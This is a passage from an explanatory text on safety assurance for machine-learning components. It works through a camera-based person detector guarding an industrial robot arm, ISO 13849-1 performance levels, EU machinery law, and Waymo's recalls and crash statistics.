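Mₘ is the trained model, and Sₖ is a sample of test inputs that meet the assumptions of the safety contract. Eₖ is the measured value of the property, such as the recall for crouching people, and VTₖ is its validation target. OTₖ is the share of errors of class k that the operation-time measures catch, and DCₖ is the required diagnostic coverage. If all n pairs hold, the developer infers that

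1 − λ ≥ AC

where λ is the failure rate of the whole component and AC is the acceptance criterion. Burton joins the two parts with the symbol ⇒ind, which stands for an inductive inference. In an ordinary implication, true premises guarantee the conclusion. Here they only make it more credible, because the samples never include every possible input and the chosen properties may leave out something that makes the component fail.

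The inference depends on choosing the right properties. Kurzidem and colleagues, for example, use a safety-related property requiring that noise below a certain size cause no more than 0.01 percent new errors on clear images. As with any noise score, meeting this target helps only if noise causes dangerous misses.

Burton's condition requires every pair to hold, so excellent recall for people standing upright cannot make up for poor recall for people crouching. It leaves the developer to choose the targets. A simple sum, which is not part of Burton's condition, can help with that:

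λ = e₁ × (1 − c₁) + e₂ × (1 − c₂) + … + eₙ × (1 − cₙ)

Here, eₖ is the rate at which the model makes errors of class k, and cₖ is the share of those errors that the checks catch. The developer can divide the permitted failures among the classes and set VTₖ and DCₖ so that the total stays within 1 − AC.

The sum is exact if every error belongs to exactly one class and all the rates describe actual use in the same unit, such as misses per person entering the robot's area. If classes overlap, the sum is too high, which errs on the side of safety. If a class is missing, the sum is too low. As before, the coverage cₖ must come from errors the current model makes.

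Since every eₖ and cₖ is an estimate, a cautious developer uses an upper bound for each error rate and a lower bound for each coverage. Three classes give six bounds, and if each holds with 95 percent confidence, the developer can guarantee only 70 percent confidence that all six hold. For 95 percent confidence overall, each bound needs about 99.2 percent, which requires more test data.

### A robot arm among workers and vehicles

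Kurzidem and colleagues built their detector in a laboratory that imitates a production hall. Trained workers walk freely around a robot arm in the middle, sometimes carrying toolboxes, and automated guided vehicles (AGVs) bring goods. The arm has to stop for a person but should keep working when an AGV passes, because a collision between the two machines would endanger nobody. An ordinary light barrier would stop the arm for both.

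Three cameras on the ceiling record colour and depth images from different angles, so a person hidden from one may be visible to another. Publicly available object detectors search the images for people and AGVs. A conventional motion-detection program runs alongside them as a fallback.

The team borrowed the structure of its ODD description from PAS 1883, a British specification for automated driving, because industrial automation has no equivalent standard. The ODD covers the environment (dust, lighting and temperature), everything that moves, and the layout of the hall, including shadows and places where something can hide a person. Each entry has limits. For example, people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second and move their arms and legs at up to 2 metres per second. The team also assumes that the AGVs' own safety functions, which don't use AI, stop them for people.

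The risk assessment produced one requirement for the whole system: "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel." To help meet it, the ML component must have a sufficiently low rate of false negatives within the ODD. Kurzidem and colleagues define "sufficiently low" by performance level b of the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

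### What a performance level measures

ISO 13849-1 applies to the parts of a machine's control system that protect people, such as the circuit that stops a press when someone opens its guard. The standard has five performance levels, from a to e. To find the required level, the developer decides whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are in danger rarely or often, and whether they could avoid the harm.

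| Level | Typical risk | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Missed entries allowed, at 60 entries an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 600,000 |
| b | Slight injury, and exposure is frequent or the harm is hard to avoid | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 6 million |
| c | Slight injury with frequent exposure and no easy escape, or serious injury with rare exposure and an easy escape | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 20 million |
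| d | Serious injury, and exposure is frequent or the harm is hard to avoid | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 60 million |
| e | Serious injury, frequent exposure, hard to avoid | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 600 million |

The last column assumes that 60 people an hour enter the robot's area and that every missed entry is a dangerous failure.

Level b normally applies only where the worst likely injury is slight, but a forceful collision with an industrial arm can break bones. The standard permits a reduction by one level if the hazardous event is improbable. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, also required a higher level, d, for the robot's safety functions unless the risk assessment justified another. The 2025 edition describes the safety functions in more detail and adds the rules for collaborative robots to its second part. An assessor should therefore ask Kurzidem and colleagues why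 level b is enough. If the reason is that the arm is light or slow, the safety requirements should include those limits on its weight or speed.

Engineers calculate the failure rate behind a performance level from the expected life of the components, the structure of the circuit and the share of hardware faults that self-tests detect. They call this share diagnostic coverage too, although it does not measure a model's errors.

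The method suits relays and processors, which fail at unpredictable moments. A trained model doesn't wear out, but it repeats the same error whenever the same image appears, so its failure rate depends on how often workers do things it fails to recognise. Running copies of one model on two computers doesn't protect against these errors, because both copies will miss the same crouching worker at the same moment. For ordinary software, ISO 13849-1 prescribes a careful development process and assigns no failure rate.

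The limit in failures per hour is still useful as an acceptance criterion, since the injury is the same whether a relay or a model fails. But the developer has to calculate the model's contribution separately, from its misses per entry. Hardware faults count toward the same limit, so if the cameras and computers account for three dangerous failures in a million hours, level b leaves fewer than seven for the model. The developer also shouldn't lower the calculated failure rate on the grounds that workers can usually step aside, because the choice of performance level already accounts for that.

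IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people, fits the problem better. It covers how dependably a sensor, or a combination of sensors, detects people under the expected environmental influences, so it addresses weaknesses in detection as well as broken parts. Kurzidem and colleagues use it to link the detector to a performance level. But they find that the machinery standards apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software and give little guidance on suitable models, metrics or countermeasures.

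### Why nine images are not enough

The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people marked in a test set of 2,520 images, a miss rate of 25.18 percent. Kurzidem and colleagues deliberately chose many difficult cases, including people behind objects and people covered from head to foot, so the detector would probably miss a smaller share in ordinary use. The measured rate raised to the ninth power is about 0.000004, the probability they compared with the hourly limit of 0.00001.

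The comparison also has to include the number of entries per hour, as the derivation of targets showed. At 60 entries an hour, and counting every missed entry as dangerous, nine independent images would give 60 × 0.000004 = 0.00024 failures an hour, which is 24 times the limit. Eleven images would still be too few. Twelve would reduce the rate to about 0.000004 an hour, which meets level b.

If the images were independent, 13 would be enough for level d and 15 for level e. One more image would make the robot ten times as safe as level b requires, with no improvement to the detector. An assessor who sees such an easy gain should suspect the independence assumption.

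Their own example of a person tying a shoe violates that assumption, since a worker who crouches in the first image is probably still crouching in the ninth. Averaging can also hide the problem in less obvious cases. Suppose the detector misses 10 percent of images in four entries out of five and 85 percent of images in the fifth. The average is 25 percent, as in the test. If the images within each entry are independent, the detector almost never misses all nine images of an easy entry, but it does so for 23 percent of the hard ones (0.85 to the ninth power). That is 4.6 percent of all entries, about 12,000 times the rate calculated by raising the 25 percent average to the ninth power.

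A lower average miss rate in ordinary use wouldn't be enough evidence either. If the detector misses people in only 1 percent of images, that may be because it always misses people in one pose, which occurs in 1 percent of entries. Then it misses 0.6 entries an hour, however many images it combines. A backup that catches 99 percent of these leaves 0.006 missed entries an hour, 600 times the limit for level b. To meet the limit, the backup can miss at most one in 60,000 people in that pose. By the rule of three, the developer would need 180,000 such entries without a miss to support that claim.

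Combining images also takes time. At an assumed ten images a second, twelve images take 1.2 seconds, in which a person at the ODD's top walking speed covers 1.9 metres. If the arm needs another half second to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres more. The cameras must therefore cover at least 2.7 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus some allowance for outstretched hands. A faster camera shortens the delay, but its images are even less independent, because images taken a sixtieth of a second apart are almost identical.

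The rule also increases false alarms, because a single detection among the nine or twelve images is enough to stop the arm. At ten images a second, one false detection in every 10,000 images would stop it 3.6 times an hour for each camera. Kurzidem and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, so it is unclear how much of the hoped-for productivity would remain.

### The second round: boxes, poses and protective suits

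The test showed where the detector fails, which is the purpose of a first round. Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the dangerous situations into three groups.

| Insufficiency | Example | Chosen measure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A box hides most of a worker from one camera | Three cameras with different views | A tall load or an AGV blocks the other views as well |
| Unusual pose | A worker crouches to tie a shoe | Motion detection without AI | A crouching person hardly moves |
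| Unexpected appearance | A worker wears a fire-protection suit | None named for this group, although motion detection serves as a general fallback | The worker stands still, or the motion seems to come from an AGV |

They also considered other measures. A part-based model looks for individual body parts, so a visible leg may be enough to find someone behind a box. Pose estimation tracks the positions of joints and could help detect people behind boxes or in unusual poses. For people in protective suits, they suggested more varied training images and methods that adapt a model to new conditions.

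Motion detection is a sensible fallback because it doesn't depend on what a person looks like, so it shares few weaknesses with the object detector. But it only partly solves the problem of unusual poses. It can detect a person bending down, but may miss them if they then stay almost still for half a minute within reach of the arm. The system could instead record that someone has entered and keep the arm stopped until it detects that person leaving. It would then depend on recognising departures correctly, which the developer would also have to test.

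The program also has to ignore the movements of the arm and the AGVs, or the arm would never run. It may then treat the movement of a worker walking close beside an AGV as part of the AGV's motion, and ignore that too. If the detector misses the same worker because of a protective suit, both channels fail together.

Kurzidem and colleagues have not yet measured how well any of these countermeasures work, and they leave both implementing and evaluating countermeasures to another round. The three cameras were in place from the beginning, but the 25 percent figure is based on each marked person in each image. There is no figure for how often all three cameras miss the same person, or for the share of missed people that motion detection catches.

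In that round, the developer should count entries instead of images. For each group in the table, people would enter the area many times, and the developer would record whether any camera detected them in time and whether motion detection responded. The result goes into the sum as eₖ × (1 − cₖ). The developer also needs ordinary recordings to find out how often each situation occurs, because the 1 percent used above is only an assumption.

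Such a test would quickly reveal large weaknesses, but it couldn't establish level b. Suppose 1,000 people enter in a crouch and the combined system detects them all. The true miss rate could still be 3 in 1,000. At 0.6 such entries an hour, that rate would mean 0.0018 missed people an hour, which is 180 times the limit.

The follow-up project, described in Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, adds three zones around the arm. The arm runs at full speed when a person is in the outer zone, slows down when they enter the middle zone, and stops when they enter the inner zone. This gives the system more than one chance to react to someone approaching. But if the same detector controls all the zones and never recognises a worker, the arm stays at full speed as that worker walks up to it. The project keeps motion detection as an extra layer, partly because of people in protective gear. At the end of 2025,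 the researchers presented the system to robot users, sensor makers and inspection bodies, and they describe the safety of AI components as an open issue.

### Improve, add a channel, restrict or stop

A developer whose system is 600 times over the limit has four options, and can combine them.

The first is to improve the detector and repeat the cycle. In the earlier bicycle example, retraining reduced the misses by a factor of five. Four improvements of that size would give a combined factor of 625, just enough to close the gap, but each would probably be harder than the last. The developer would still need about 180,000 trials, or some other strong argument, to show that the gap had closed. Another round makes sense when the misses have a cause the developer understands and can remove, such as a lack of crouching people in the training images, but it makes little sense as the only plan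 for a gap this large.

An added channel can achieve more if it works on a different principle. A safety laser scanner measures distances and responds to anything solid in its field of view, including people who are upright, crouching or wearing a suit. But it also responds to AGVs, so the arm would stop for them again.

The developer could avoid this problem by reversing the task, so that the arm stops for every object unless the system recognises it as an AGV. A strange pose or an unfamiliar suit then leads to an unnecessary stop instead of a collision, much as an unclear sound in the road-surface example led to the cautious result "not dry". The dangerous errors are now mistaking a person for an AGV and overlooking a person beside one. Recognising AGVs is a smaller task than recognising people and may be easier to test. If the AGVs can reliably report their own positions, the arm may not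 need an ML component to recognise them.

Restricting the task reduces the number of demands or the harm from a miss. If workers entered once in an eight-hour shift instead of 60 times an hour, missed entries would fall by a factor of 480, from 0.006 to 0.0000125 an hour, which is still slightly above the limit. A permanently slower or weaker arm could make a collision harmless enough to justify level b or even make the detector unnecessary. But Kurzidem and colleagues want the detector because slow robots and fences reduce productivity.

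The last option is to stop relying on the detector for safety. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* describes a demonstration in which the camera system supplements conventional protection such as light barriers. On the present evidence, this is the right role for it. If the detector misses a person while a barrier protects the workers, the only loss is time. The operator can also compare the two systems. Whenever a worker crosses the barrier and the detector doesn't respond, the recording contains a real miss for the next causal analysis.

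A year of this limited release without an accident shows that the barrier and the detector together were safe, but someone may propose removing the barrier because "the AI has worked so far". To judge the detector alone, the developer has to count the people it missed while the barrier was there. By the rule of three, showing fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures an hour takes 300,000 hours without a miss, which is a year and a half of single shifts in 100 robot cells.

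### European law for ML safety components

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It requires manufacturers to assess risks and reduce them first by designing out hazards, then by adding protection against those that remain, and finally by informing users of any remaining risk. For the robot, this means making the arm lighter or slower before improving the detector, and using a sign that tells workers not to crouch only as the last measure.

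One of the regulation's binding requirements is that errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. No ML detector could meet this requirement literally, because some errors always remain. But if the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer can therefore use an argument about residual error rates as part of its case for compliance, provided it can show that nothing safer was practicable.

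The regulation singles out safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to the European Parliament, a third party must assess these components before sale, as well as such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in use or also models that stop learning after development, as most do.

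The narrower reading is supported by another part of the regulation, which requires manufacturers to consider hazards that arise over the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. That requirement makes sense only if the behaviour changes after sale. However, the reasons for putting a product on the strict list include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Both apply to a fixed detector as much as to one that keeps learning, which supports the wider reading.

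The answer may matter little to a company that sells a person detector as a separate product. Devices for detecting people are on a second list, for which manufacturers may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the law recognises as a way to comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that none yet addresses AI under the machinery rules, so the company would probably need an outside assessor either way. For a robot maker that builds its own detector into a machine, the meaning of "self-evolving" could decide whether an outside assessor is needed, because the regulation defines a safety component as something sold independently.

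A system that counts as self-evolving must also stay within its defined task and movement space and record data on its safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must keep these data for a year. For all control systems, a log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. If the arm hit someone, these records would help to establish which model was running and what it had detected.

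Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, machinery no longer falls directly under the technical requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist, a manufacturer can follow those made for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that its AI system meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

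Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers without binding rules for two years on matters such as data governance for AI safety components. The gap is real, but moving machinery out of the AI Act did not create it, because the Omnibus also postponed the Act's own duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. The greater danger is that the Commission misses the date or writes weaker requirements. EUROGIP also thinks the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

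The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as one, and the provider determines the system's intended purpose. The same person detector could therefore fall outside the high-risk category if it supplements a light barrier, but inside it if it replaces the barrier. A manufacturer that later removes the barrier changes both the detector's legal position and its safety requirements.

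### Writing the assurance argument

The robot's assessor needs to see how the developer gets from 1,897 misses in a test to a claim about injuries. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* sets this out in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects claims, the reasoning behind them and the evidence. The top claim is that the component meets its safety contract. The diagram shows the context beside this claim, such as the required failure rate, along with assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the system. One assumption is that a separate argument covers hardware faults and ordinary software mistakes.

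The strategy below the top claim is to show that the developer has found the insufficiencies and their causes, and has reduced or contained each one. This leads to more specific claims. Applied to the robot, those about the requirements and the data are:

- The description of the hall and of the people in it is complete enough to derive requirements and select images.
- The requirements on the model are sufficient to keep the arm from hitting people.
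- The developer knows the model's limitations well enough for the rest of the system to compensate for them.
- The images represent the hall, include the known triggering conditions, and are different for training and testing.
- The labels are accurate.

The developer keeps dividing each claim until a test result, an analysis or a review can support it directly. A good argument also includes a record of why a claim might be false. For the robot, part of that record could look like this.

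| Claim or assumption | Support | Counter-argument | State after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level b is strict enough | Risk assessment | A forceful collision can cause serious injury | Needs justification |
| Combining nine images meets the limit | 1,897 misses among 7,532 marked people | The limit is a rate per hour, and misses persist from image to image | Refuted |
| Motion detection catches the people the model misses | Engineering judgement | A crouching person hardly moves | Not measured |
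| Nobody walks faster than 1.6 metres per second | Standards on human movement | People run when they are in a hurry | Needs a site rule or a larger monitored area |
| AGVs stop for people on their own | Assumption | The site may use AGVs that nobody has checked | Needs evidence from the AGV supplier |

The refuted claim should stay in the record. Otherwise, a new team member may later propose the nine-image calculation again, and an assessor can't see that the developer considered and rejected it.

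*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* also describes how to separate the safety argument from a second argument about how far to trust it. The second argument examines the assertions that the context is valid, that the evidence is sound, and that the conclusion follows from the evidence. These distinctions are useful for the nine-image calculation, where the evidence, a count of 1,897 misses, may be sound but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Checking the labels again or adding more images of the same kind would not fix that problem.

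For each assertion, the developer gives reasons to believe it, lists the remaining doubts (called assurance deficits), and explains why they are too small to matter. Several methods, including the belief calculations used earlier for test results, are intended to turn these doubts into a single figure for confidence in the whole argument. As in those earlier calculations, much of the result depends on expert judgement.

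The number of resolved doubts is also a poor guide to the robot's safety. A developer might settle 19 of 20, including those about the lighting, the labels and the camera mounts, and leave open only whether the system notices a crouching worker who keeps still. At 60 entries an hour, with one in 100 in that pose, failing to notice these workers could put the robot 60,000 times over its limit.

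## Monitoring and correction after release: automated vehicles

The assurance argument for an automated vehicle describes the software and the roads as they were at release. Afterwards, road crews close lanes, new kinds of vehicle appear, and the developer changes the software. The argument may also rest on assumptions that were false from the start but that no test exposed. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* lists an argument's continued validity among the things a developer can be uncertain about, and concludes that the developer has to keep refining the argument after release.

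| What the operator records | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| How often the vehicles meet rain, darkness, roadworks and other conditions | Wrong weights in the measured failure rate |
| Disagreements between sensors, alerts from onboard monitors, requests for remote help | A new triggering condition or a gradual change in the surroundings |
| Traffic violations and near misses | Failures that happened to hurt nobody |
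| Collisions and the injuries they cause | False assumptions about speed, braking or other people's behaviour |
| Citations, complaints, and reports from police, schools and road crews | Errors that nothing in the vehicle noticed |

The vehicle's own data cannot replace the outside reports in the last row, because a pedestrian whom every sensor misses does not appear in the log.

### From a field event to a corrected system

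After a dangerous event, the operator and the developer have to do the following:

1. Save the sensor data, the software and map versions, and any exchange with remote staff.
2. Decide at once whether the event could soon happen again. If it could, restrict the vehicles.
3. Search the fleet's recordings for similar events, including those without consequences.
4. Trace the cause, using the same causal analysis as before release.
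5. Choose a correction and write down what result would show that it works.
6. Test the new version on the original event, on variations of it, and on everything else the change could affect.
7. Install it on a few vehicles before the rest, and lift the restriction in stages.
8. Revise the assurance argument and keep counting events of this kind.

The interim restriction comes before the causal analysis because finding a cause can take weeks. It narrows the ODD, for instance by keeping the cars off certain roads in heavy rain. When imposing the restriction, the operator should decide what evidence would justify lifting it, since every day of lost service adds pressure to lift it early.

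The best public records of this process concern Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In the United States, a manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall usually means new software or a new restriction rather than a workshop visit.

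The date of a recall is a poor guide to how long the danger lasted. Waymo's May 2025 recall over collisions with roadside barriers, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers only software versions that predate a November 2024 release. An assessor also needs the dates of the events, the restriction and the update.

### School buses: one hazard with several causes

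Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. The system already had a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and made it drive on.

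The triggering condition was an encounter with a stopped school bus in which the predictions made the car appear to be an obstacle. The insufficiency was in how the new predictions interacted with an older rule. Developers often use trained models for such predictions, but Waymo did not state in the filing whether it did, or whether the predictions were wrong. The rule may have misused correct predictions. Waymo left the cause-of-defect field blank, as it did in its later filings on flooded roads and construction zones.

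Waymo found the first event through field monitoring on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the corrected software reached every car between 5 and 17 November. In the corrected software, the goal of clearing the way no longer overrides the requirement to wait. The correction is a design-time measure, although Waymo applied it after release. The filing mentions "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests or their results.

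Waymo did not restrict the cars in the meantime. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the Austin school district asked Waymo in November to stop operating during the hours when its buses ran, and Waymo refused. Waymo argued that it handles school buses better than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That total is weak evidence without knowing how often human drivers encountered school buses. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have prevented most of the cars' encounters with school buses at a modest cost, so the case for an interim restriction was strong.

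The violations continued after the update. One on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, described in its preliminary findings. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

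The November update could not have prevented this. Remote assistance is an operation-time measure, so the safety argument should include its error rate, as it would for any other check. Suppose the fleet's cars send 200 such questions a week and assistants get 1 percent of them wrong. Two cars a week would receive permission to pass a bus illegally. The developer could train the assistants better, or keep the car stopped whenever its own sensors still detect an extended stop arm.

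In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

That record is some evidence of improvement. Waymo linked 12 citations to the original defect over 50 days in 2025, or about 1.7 a week. By November 2026 there had been roughly 20 school weeks since March. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a citation give a 95% upper bound of 0.15 a week, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. The calculation assumes that police and school districts were looking just as hard for violations and that the cars met at least as many school buses. It also does not show which of several changes caused the improvement,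 so NHTSA is right to ask for the cause of each later incident.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems with construction zones on freeways (motorways) show what can happen when an operator lifts a restriction. The sequence of events below comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and later press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
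| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, this time until it has found and addressed the root causes |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving resumes |
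| August | Waymo widens its service area in California |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The triggering condition was a freeway closure marked by signs or cones, sometimes with another hazard the car was trying to avoid. Waymo named two insufficiencies: the system failed to recognise the construction zone and/or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A failure to recognise cones could well come from a trained detector, and a wrong priority could come from hand-written rules or a trained planner. Waymo did not identify in the filing which component was at fault in any of the cars.

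The remedy included design-time changes that improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also included operation-time measures: the car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, Waymo keeps better track of planned closures, and remote staff can do more to help a car that has entered one. The combination makes sense because a car that doesn't recognise a closure from its cameras may still have it on the map. But neither the map nor the slowdown measure helps if the closure is unplanned and the car doesn't recognise it.

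The filing contains no test results for the remedy, and the incidents in October and November showed that it was insufficient. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles saw an "imminent hazard to public safety" because people were working in the construction zones. The department also pointed to a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

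Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The only remedy so far is to stay off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, but this is weak evidence that the closures were safe to enter, because the car had no control over whether anybody was standing in the lane.

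The spring events also show that field failures can't always be counted as independent. Thirteen cars entered closed lanes, but on only three days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 events carry about as much information as three independent ones. The clustering has one advantage, because if someone notices the first car's mistake within minutes, the operator can send every other car around the closure.

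### Flooded roads: detecting the hazard is not enough

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed but kept driving. The flood swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

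The triggering condition was deep water on a higher-speed road, and the insufficiency was that the system might slow but not stop after detecting it. Any camera model involved apparently worked, since the system detected the water. But the phrase "potentially untraversable" is also consistent with a perception problem, because a system that could judge depth reliably would have had a clear reason to stop. Training on more images of floods would not fix a planner that fails to stop for detected water, and a stricter planner would stop for every puddle if the system can't distinguish puddles from floods.

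On the same day, Waymo used weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was a good interim measure because it didn't depend on the cars recognising the water. Waymo had not developed a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests that the restriction did not prevent every case, although the filing concerns faster roads and some of these streets may have been slower. An operator can check whether such a restriction covers the right roads by searching its recordings for water on the roads left open to its cars.

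### A hidden police officer and a hidden child

In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, based on the recall filing, reports that passing traffic then hid the officer from the car, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle.

The triggering condition was that the car could not see the officer for a few seconds, and the insufficiency was that the earlier signal no longer held the car back. The accounts of the filing don't state whether an ML component was involved. The system may have recognised the gesture correctly and then failed to retain it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, six months after the crash.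 Neither account mentions test results, and by the end of November it was too early to tell whether the problem would recur.

A collision can also occur without any obvious error by the system. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and noted that the child had run out from behind a double-parked car during the morning drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car was traveling at 17 mph before it braked. The child reported minor injuries.

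Even a perfect detector could not have detected the child much earlier if the parked car blocked the view. The assumption that 17 mph was slow enough there therefore needs examining. With a reaction time of half a second and a braking deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 metres from 10 mph. If a child appears 6 metres ahead, only the slower car stops in time. The correction may therefore be to lower the car's speed near schools at certain hours, whatever the detector's error rate.

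### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo has published an outline of its safety case, but not the complete case with all its evidence. The case's top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The outline separates hazards that come from the vehicle's design, from its driving behaviour and from the operation of the service. Before a release, Waymo predicts from tests and analyses that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it then checks this prediction against experience on the road. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), most of them at Waymo, say that crash rates contribute, alongside other methods, to "continuous confidence growth".

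The latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* explains that Waymo counts its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and compares them with police data on human drivers' crashes in the same areas. Waymo adjusts these police figures for location and road type, and leaves out freeways.

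| Outcome | Reduction reported | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Range from chance in Waymo's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | about 1,026 | about 185 | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | about 58 | about 3 | 85–99% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | about 92 | 6 or 7 | 85–98% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes Waymo says it avoided, and the last column gives a 95 percent interval calculated from the counts. This interval treats the human rate as exact, so the full uncertainty is larger. Waymo publishes 95 percent intervals for its crash rates on its website. Over 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* found 91 percent fewer vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes in which an airbag opened, with an interval from 76 to 98 percent. None of the 11 crash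 types showed a statistically significant increase.

Several choices in the comparison with human drivers favour Waymo, but they seem too small to explain the reduction in injury crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo applies a 32 percent correction to human injury crashes because drivers don't report all of them. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. The cars often drive empty between trips, so there are fewer people inside to injure. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the cities get hardly any snow.

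An independent study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, examined about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic adds that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers, but that its overall crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher. Austin accounts for far fewer miles than the total, so its figure could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to report cities separately.

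The evidence is much weaker for the rarest outcomes, such as fatal crashes. Drivers in the United States have slightly more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the rule of three would only support the claim that their rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the national average. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

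Crash totals are also slow to show that a new release has made the software worse. The fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or about 15 million every four weeks. At its long-run rate, the expected number of serious crashes in four weeks is 0.17. If an update made such crashes ten times as frequent, the expected number would rise to 1.7, and there would still be an 18 percent chance of seeing none in the first four weeks.

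The injury record is even weaker evidence about a single component. If the camera model started to miss twice as many pedestrians but lidar detected nearly all of the ones it missed, pedestrian injuries might hardly change, yet the vehicle would have lost much of its protection against a lidar failure. To detect this, the developer has to record how often one sensor corrects another. The injury count also omits failures that ended without a collision. The school-bus violations and the closed-lane incidents added nothing to it, and the freeway incidents took place on roads that the comparison excludes.

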